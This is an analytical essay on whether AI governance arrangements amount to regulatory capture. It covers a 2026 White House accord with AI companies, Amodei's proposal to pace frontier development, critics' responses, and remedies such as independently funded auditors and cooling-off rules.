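On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee it all.

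The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

In early December the companies accepted deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

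The companies will therefore choose and hire the people who check them. An auditor who reports serious faults may lose the client, and other developers may avoid hiring her. She may also start work before her client has adopted the standards she is supposed to check it against. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards, so they will have a large part in deciding what counts as passing.

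The accord could still do some good. An auditor with proper access might find a fault the company missed, and six companies that make the same public promise can embarrass one that breaks it. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the government's AI task force also told developers in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the accord gives the task force no new legal power to punish a company that stays silent.

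Whether this is capture depends on why the accord is so weak. The companies may have wanted a voluntary agreement to avoid a law. Some of Wei and colleagues' experts feared that earlier voluntary commitments would set the agenda for regulation in this way. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. If Congress copied them unchanged, developers would have a legal right to pick their own auditors.

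But the government seems to have wanted a voluntary agreement too. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Two weeks before the signing, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings about AI as meeting political resistance in Washington. If the government would have refused to regulate no matter what the companies said, the accord is weak policy but not capture. But the same industry had given generously to Trump's inauguration, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it helped create the government's reluctance.

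### Is Amodei's plan regulatory capture?

Amodei wants binding rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his September call for a slowdown, he argued that AI was advancing too fast for work on its risks to keep up. He acknowledged that his company had been accused of regulatory capture before for supporting regulation. His November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, starts from the idea that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it.

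His plan would require developers to assess their models' risks and submit to independent audits. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access", as Mowshowitz (2026) describes it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and the government could block training or releases.

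David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan regulatory capture. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), he argues that the cost of complying would fall hardest on small companies that build models for businesses. Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reports that he had asked in September why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

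Sacks is right that fixed costs favour large companies. Suppose audits and resident evaluators cost $20 million a year. That would be 0.04% of revenue for a developer that brings in $50 billion, but 20% for one that brings in $100 million. A law could avoid this by exempting small developers. One of Wei and colleagues' experts thought it made little sense to call regulation a barrier to entry when a single training run costs a billion dollars, since that expense already keeps newcomers out.

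An exemption may not last, though. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that today's most advanced model will soon be ordinary. He expects the cost of a given ability to fall about tenfold in a year. A law covering every model as capable as one that costs $1 billion to build now would cover $100 million models in a year and $10 million models in two. A law based on spending could miss small developers, who could soon build models with abilities that are dangerous today without reaching the spending limit. Ball would regulate the leading companies as a whole instead of particular models.

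The waiting period could help either the leading developer or its followers, depending on which models it covers. It would hold back the leader and let followers gain up to 90 days if it applied only to models stronger than any already in use. If every developer had to wait after each large improvement, followers would find it harder to catch up. Judging Sacks's charge requires seeing this clause in an actual bill.

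Sacks's other argument, that companies can slow down by themselves, is partly true. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. But competition between developers makes it hard for one company to accept a much longer delay alone.

The charge of capture would look right if a bill based on the plan burdened small developers whose models pose little danger, mostly required what Anthropic already does, or lost Anthropic's support once Congress removed an advantage for large companies. It would look wrong if the bill exempted harmless models, imposed costs that Anthropic doesn't already bear, and Anthropic still supported it after officials rather than developers gained the power to choose the auditors. Anthropic profiting from the law wouldn't be enough to prove the charge, because a rule can benefit both a company and the public.

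Other critics think the plan asks for too little. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. If that is right, the greater danger is a mild law that lets politicians feel they have dealt with the problem.

Congress has not yet passed such a law, so there is no law to call captured. Wei and colleagues warn against alleging capture while a debate is still going on, and note that companies often do so when it serves their own interests, citing statements by Andreessen Horowitz, among others. A sensible way to use Amodei's ideas would be to let people with no stake in the companies write the bill. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, similarly favours regulation but not a solution left to Anthropic and OpenAI.

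### The case against a central regulator

Ball thinks a single government regulator would be a mistake, partly because it would give every interest group one place to apply pressure. He proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer couldn't be sued for harm that customers cause by misusing its models. The private bodies would compete on price, standards and methods of inspection, under government supervision.

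This has an advantage, since a company that captures one body has not captured the others, and the government could withdraw a captured body's authorisation. But developers would choose which body certifies them, so the bodies would be tempted to compete by being lenient. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate mortgage investments and could take their business elsewhere, and many top-rated investments later failed. Ball includes safeguards against lenient certification, but they depend on government supervisors whom the industry could also capture.

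A voluntary scheme may also miss the developer that most needs checking. A reckless company could stay out and accept the risk of lawsuits, particularly if it expected to go bankrupt before it had to pay.

*Law Proofing the Future* goes further and argues against most new laws aimed at particular technologies, because incumbents tend to shape them. It proposes relying on general laws against fraud and negligence, which judges apply to new cases. Hundreds of courts are harder to lobby than one agency. However, courts mostly act after the harm, and no company could compensate the victims of a disaster that killed a million people. Preventing such a disaster requires somebody to check dangerous systems in advance, even if capture makes the checks less reliable.

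### Do concessions reward threats?

Paying opponents to accept oversight may create more opponents. Suppose one billionaire can delay a safety law at a cost to the public of $20 billion, and will stop for $5 billion. Paying him saves $15 billion if nobody else asks for money. But if four others see the payment and demand the same, the government pays $25 billion, which is more than the delay would have cost. A threat can be worth making even if it will probably fail. If preparing a campaign costs $50 million and a successful threat earns $1 billion, the threat is profitable on average when it has more than a 5% chance of success.

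Governments can reduce this danger by offering general protections instead of paying whoever can obstruct oversight. For example, a law could promise compensation to every owner whose property the state seizes, or let every developer that passes the same tests operate. It could also give early access to new medicines to all seriously ill patients, not only to a dying founder who donates to senators. People would get these protections whether or not they threatened to obstruct oversight, so a threat would gain them nothing extra.

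One way to tell the difference is to ask whether someone with no power to obstruct would get the same thing. Compensation for "any company with more than $50 billion of data centres" sounds general but might cover only a handful of companies. The girl in Azerbaijan wouldn't qualify for most of what a government might offer billionaires, though she could benefit from a rule that made new medicines available to everyone.

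Even with general protections, powerful people can threaten to block a law unless the general rule suits them. A rule that treats everyone equally may also not satisfy someone who wants control, as Musk did at OpenAI. A government facing such a person may have to choose between a private deal and a fight. It has more reason to fight when more people could make similar demands later.

To refuse a demand, a government must also be able to withstand the threat behind it. A government with its own AI experts and secure funding for its regulator can ignore more threats than one that depends on a few companies for knowledge and donations.

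### Which safeguards would help?

Wei and colleagues present their remedies as directions for research, so most judgements about how well safeguards would work for AI are inferences.

Disclosure of political money is the least controversial proposal. The Campaign Legal Center wants rules that make donations easier to trace, including those that pass through nonprofits. Voters could then learn who is paying for an advertisement, and researchers could compare donors' spending with their investments. But most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough. In 2023, for example, industry took part in 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission, even though those meetings are made public.

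Campaign-finance reform would go further by limiting the money itself. The Campaign Legal Center wants regulators to enforce the separation between super PACs and candidates, and wants to overturn the legal framework behind *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that opened the way to unlimited election spending by corporations. Overturning it would require the court to reverse itself or 38 states to approve a constitutional amendment, so it is unlikely to happen soon. Spending limits would restrain groups that favour safety rules as well as their opponents.

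Congress might find it easier to cap donations to presidential inaugurations. Presidents traditionally set their own limits on these donations, until Trump accepted very large ones. Neither reform would stop a billionaire from influencing politics by buying a newspaper or a social network.

Independent funding for auditors is more promising. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested something similar in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the results don't show how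 much the source of payment mattered.

AI companies could likewise pay a levy into a fund, and a public body could assign the auditors. This would require little change to the White House Accord, which already commits the companies to hiring an auditor. But AI auditors, unlike pollution inspectors, have no agreed instrument for measuring danger, and few people have the skills to do the work. Auditors might also still go easy on a developer that could hire them later.

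Cooling-off periods address that temptation by stopping officials from working or lobbying for the companies they regulated, perhaps for two years. Cédric O left office in 2022 and was lobbying for Mistral in 2023, so a strict two-year ban would have covered him. But a ban would make it harder for a government short of AI specialists to recruit them, since a researcher might refuse a two-year post that shut her out of her field for another two. The government could help by paying former officials during the ban. A narrower ban, on lobbying but not on research, would also deter fewer people.

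A law could prevent one investor or founder from controlling a company by limiting each shareholder to, for example, 10% of the votes, however many shares they owned. This might make shareholding more attractive to people who feel they have no say, but it would do little about regulatory capture, because a company with a thousand small shareholders can lobby as hard as one with a single owner. The limit might even weaken safety, because founders with a majority of the votes can delay a profitable model despite shareholders' complaints, though they can also release a dangerous one. These founders would also fight the limit, as Zuckerberg's efforts to keep his majority suggest.

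Expiry dates can stop a concession from outliving its purpose. A developer's exemption from an audit, for example, could end after two years unless Congress renews it. Those who benefit will still lobby for renewal. The United States introduced a temporary tax credit for research in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times, and made it permanent in 2015. An expiry date is therefore most useful if the stricter rule applies automatically when the concession ends, so that deadlock in Congress leads to more oversight.

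Exemptions from safety rules should be temporary. Protections for property could last, since a promise not to seize someone's shares is worth little if it ends in five years, provided that these protections never prevent the government from stopping a dangerous system.
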